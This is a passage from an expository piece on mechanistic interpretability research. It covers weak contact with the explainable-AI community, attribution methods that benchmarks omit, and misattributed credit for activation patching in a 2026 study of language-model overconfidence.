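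There has been less contact with XAI. "Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability", a 2025 agenda, has 29 authors, including Sharkey, Nanda, Casper, Geiger and Martin Wattenberg, who had helped create a saliency method called SmoothGrad. But none of the inventors of LRP or integrated gradients took part. Neither the benchmark's original comparison nor the shared task included LRP, and Arora and colleagues complain that recent benchmarks leave out conductance. Both tracks of the benchmark measure only a model's internals and output, not whether a circuit helps a person understand or predict anything.

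Some credit to earlier work is also still missing. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) uses EAP-IG to study why language models overstate their confidence. In describing the method, it cites Hanna and colleagues for EAP-IG but credits activation patching to the ROME paper, as Nanda's guide did in 2022. It also presents activation times gradient as a formula from 2023.
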